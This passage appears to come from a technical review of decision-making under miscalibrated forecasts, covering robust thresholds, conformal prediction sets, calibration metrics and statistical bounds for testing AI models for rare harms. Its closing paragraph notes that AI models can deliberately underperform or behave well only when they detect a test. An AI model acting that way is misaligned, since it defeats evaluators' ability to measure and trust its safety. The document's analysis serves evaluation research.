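Without a shift, the robust rule yields 2% less utility than the plug-in rule for bicycles and 4% less for houses. Under the shift that is worst for the plug-in rule, it yields 5% and 7% more. For a user who expects one of these two cases, the robust rule does better on average only if the user gives the shift a probability of at least 37% for bicycles or 45% for houses. The experiment confirms the theory under shifts built to fit its assumptions, but it does not measure how often real shifts resemble them.

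### A limit on the calibration error

Sometimes a user knows only that the calibration error is at most α. For this case, *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) derives the treatment threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Let t be the threshold for perfectly calibrated forecasts. If no forecast value is off by more than α, t still minimizes worst-case regret as long as it lies between α and 1 − α. A threshold of 0.75 therefore stays the same for any α up to 0.25, as in the earlier analysis of minimax regret with a symmetric margin.

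The threshold moves only near the ends of the scale, where the range of possible probabilities is cut off at 0 or 1 and is no longer centered on the forecast. Suppose a treatment helps an ill patient 19 times as much as it harms a healthy one, so that t = 0.05. With α = 0.08, a forecast of 0.03 is consistent with any true probability from 0 to 0.11. The midpoint is 0.055, which is above t, so the doctor should treat. The new threshold is 2t − α = 0.02, and once α reaches 0.10 the doctor should treat everyone.

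If α limits the average error instead of the largest one, the threshold can move much further, because the average can be small even when the errors for a few patients are large. With α = 0.052, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.012, but only to 0.048 when α limits every error.

Rothblum and Yona tested the cautious threshold on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The threshold improved decisions when they trained the model on few patients. With more training data, a large α made the doctor too cautious and lost a lot of utility. The model did not take into account whether patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen, and it was much less well calibrated for those who had. For these patients, using the model was worse at some thresholds than treating everyone or no one. Setting α to 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm.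 But a user has to choose α before seeing the errors, and would have needed a reason to expect larger errors in this group.

### Prediction sets for agents that avoid bad outcomes

Calibrated probabilities suit an agent that cares about average utility. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that instead wants the highest utility it can reach with probability at least 1 − α. They prove that this agent should use maximin over a prediction set, which is a set of outcomes for each case that includes the true one with probability at least 1 − α. With the best choice of prediction sets, the agent does as well as it could if it knew the exact probabilities.

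In one paper's medical example, a program chooses what to do after a chest X-ray. If the list of possible diagnoses contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utility is 0 for doing nothing, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for further tests, so the program orders tests.

The method can use any forecaster. It adjusts a single number until its lists of possible outcomes include the true outcome in enough held-out cases. Poor probabilities make the lists less useful, but they don't affect the guarantee. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely.

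An agent that maximized expected utility with a calibrated model did nothing for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, the cautious method reduced this share to less than 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a test of film recommendations, the cautious method recommended films that users disliked 75% less often, but average utility fell by 15%. The calibrated agent had the highest average utility in both tests, so its forecasts were adequate for its own goal.

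### When the agent selects its own cases

A guarantee that holds on average over all patients may fail for the patients given a particular action. If the lists miss the true diagnosis for 5% of patients and the program recommends surgery for 4%, the lists could be wrong for every patient recommended surgery. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. This is harder because the lists determine which action each patient is given, and therefore which patients each guarantee covers.

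On the X-ray data, the new method met the 95% target for every action, while the earlier methods landed above or below it. The new method also made fewer critical errors, but its guaranteed utility was slightly lower than that of the best earlier method. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, which the other methods never did.

Guarantees for rare actions need a lot of data. Zhu and colleagues show that the lists for an action include the truth at most 1 − α + K/((n + 1)P) of the time, where K is the number of actions, n the number of held-out cases and P the action's share of cases. The last term limits how overcautious the lists can be. With four actions and 2,000 held-out cases, it is 0.4 percentage points for an action chosen half the time, but 7 points for one chosen 2.72% of the time. The 7-point limit has no effect, because coverage can't exceed 100%.

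Selection can also cause problems when forecasts are calibrated for each option separately. Suppose the forecast for option A is always 0.5, the forecast for option B is 0.4 or 0.6 equally often, and both are calibrated. Suppose also that A succeeds 20% of the time when B's forecast is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6. A plug-in agent picks A exactly when A does badly, and succeeds 40% of the time overall. It would succeed 50% of the time if it always picked the same option. Similarly, the pessimistic learner tends to select options whose uncertainty it underestimates.

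Decision calibration would reveal the problem, because when the agent picks A, the average forecast is 0.5 but the success rate is 0.2. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) studies an agent that has several calibrated forecasts but no such check. The same forecasts can then be consistent with several truths, and the agent can choose the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff across all of them. In this example, that policy always picks the same option.

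### Shifts, feedback and adversaries

A change in the mix of cases can break decision calibration even if nothing else changes. Suppose 80% of patients with a forecast of 0.95 are ill, as are all patients with a forecast of 0.85. The errors cancel when the two groups are the same size. If a new clinic has three patients from the first group for every one from the second, the forecasts imply that treatment is worth 0.70 per treated patient, but it is actually worth 0.40.

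In *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, Preciado (2026) calculates which extra tests would cover a given family of such changes. In a simulation with 240 types of situation and changes along three features, full coverage required three extra tests, and two of them removed at least 81% of the worst possible bias. The method assumes that each type of situation leads to the same outcomes as before.

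In a second simulation, Preciado corrected a forecaster in two ways, one tailored to the decision and one generic. With 100,000 new episodes, both corrected versions had a certified error below 0.04 for every change within a chosen range, while the uncorrected forecaster could not meet that limit for any of them. The generic correction reduced costs by 3.2% and the tailored one by 2.6%. This suggests decision-specific tests may be more useful for checking a forecaster than for improving it.

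Forecasts can also change what they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because of a traffic forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a correct forecast may then not exist. Suppose a plant operator shuts down whenever the forecast probability of an accident is above 1%, and the probability is well above 1% if the plant keeps running. Any forecast above 1% will be too high, and any other forecast will be too low. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can still pass calibration tests in such settings by randomizing its predictions. The algorithms for doing this have guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

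Calibration guarantees cover averages over many predictions, so an adversary who cares about one large decision can distort the prediction behind it and leave the average almost unchanged. If a forecaster is exactly right 9,999 times and gives a probability of 0 to a disaster that then happens, its average error is 0.0001. Weighting errors by what is at stake would reveal this error, but only after the disaster.

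### What a user can check

The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between a forecast and how often the event occurs when that forecast is made. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a low error guarantees good decisions, but that users often can't estimate it. If forecasts can take any value, hardly any two cases share the same forecast, so users can't measure how often the event occurs for each one.

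Another measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster, can be estimated, but a small distance does not guarantee good decisions. One of their examples applies directly to the doctor. Suppose 75% of patients are ill, and the forecaster gives every ill patient a probability of illness of 0.749 and every healthy patient 0.751. These forecasts are within 0.001 of a constant 0.75, which would be perfectly calibrated. But the doctor treats only the healthy patients and loses an average of 0.75 per patient.

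Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error, which adds up the errors within a range of forecasts, divides by the total number of cases and takes the largest result for any range. It is 0.19 in this example, so it reveals the problem. In the doctor's units, the plug-in rule's loss exceeds that of the best rule that treats everyone above some cutoff by at most eight times this error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a measure that users can also estimate, and its guarantee is not limited to cutoff rules.

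A user with a single decision needs only one average for each action. About 10,000 outcomes are enough to estimate such an average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the agent takes an action in only 1% of cases, the user needs about a million cases to get 10,000 outcomes for that action. The user also has to learn what happened when the agent did nothing, which many records don't show.

### Checking the probability of rare disasters

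Even a perfect record gives limited assurance about rare events. If an accident has probability p, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the approximate 95% upper bound on p after n clean runs. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody suffered a particular side effect.

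For a plant operator with 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the accident probability is 0.003. Setting the top of the ambiguity set to this bound guards against accidents that are missing from the record, which conditional value-at-risk and the KL-based rules ignore. If an accident has a utility of −10, the expected utility of a run is at least −0.03. But if an accident has a utility of −1,000,000, the operator needs 3 million clean runs to reduce the worst-case expected loss per run to 1.

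*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the operator's runs included a certain manoeuvre, the bound for runs with it is about 6%. An agent that starts using that manoeuvre in every run can no longer rely on the 0.3% bound.

When there are many possible kinds of accident, the user can count them all as one event and apply 3/n to the total. Bounding each kind separately takes more data. With a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the bound for each of 1,000 kinds is 9.9/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops methods for this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of failure types that testing has not yet revealed.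 One bound it examines uses the number of types seen exactly once. If six types have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new type is roughly 6 in 3,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean test should change someone's beliefs about an AI model. With 299 clean trials, a tester can reject a harm rate of 1% at the 95% level. Telling a low rate from half that rate is much harder. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't halve its odds relative to the lower rate.

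Tests that better distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones can reduce the number of trials. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a procedure triggers harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. One clean result then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With ordinary prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results if the harm rates were 1 in 1,000 for an unsafe model and 1 in 2,000 for an acceptable one. However, the tester has to know both percentages, and a procedure that triggers harm equally often in both kinds of model gives no evidence about which kind is being tested.

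Simulation can also help estimate the probability of rare failures. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a method that approaches a failure in stages, each with a probability of about one in ten given the one before. For a one-in-a-million failure, direct simulation needs about 100 million trials, while this method needs 6,000 if each of its six stages uses 1,000. The method requires a measure of how close each trial came to failure. *SCARCE* learns this measure from data, so the estimate can be wrong if the data are missing a route to failure.

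All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way during and after testing. Kaur notes that AI models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. If a model behaves well only in tests, even 3 million trials without harm give no upper bound on how often it will cause harm in use.
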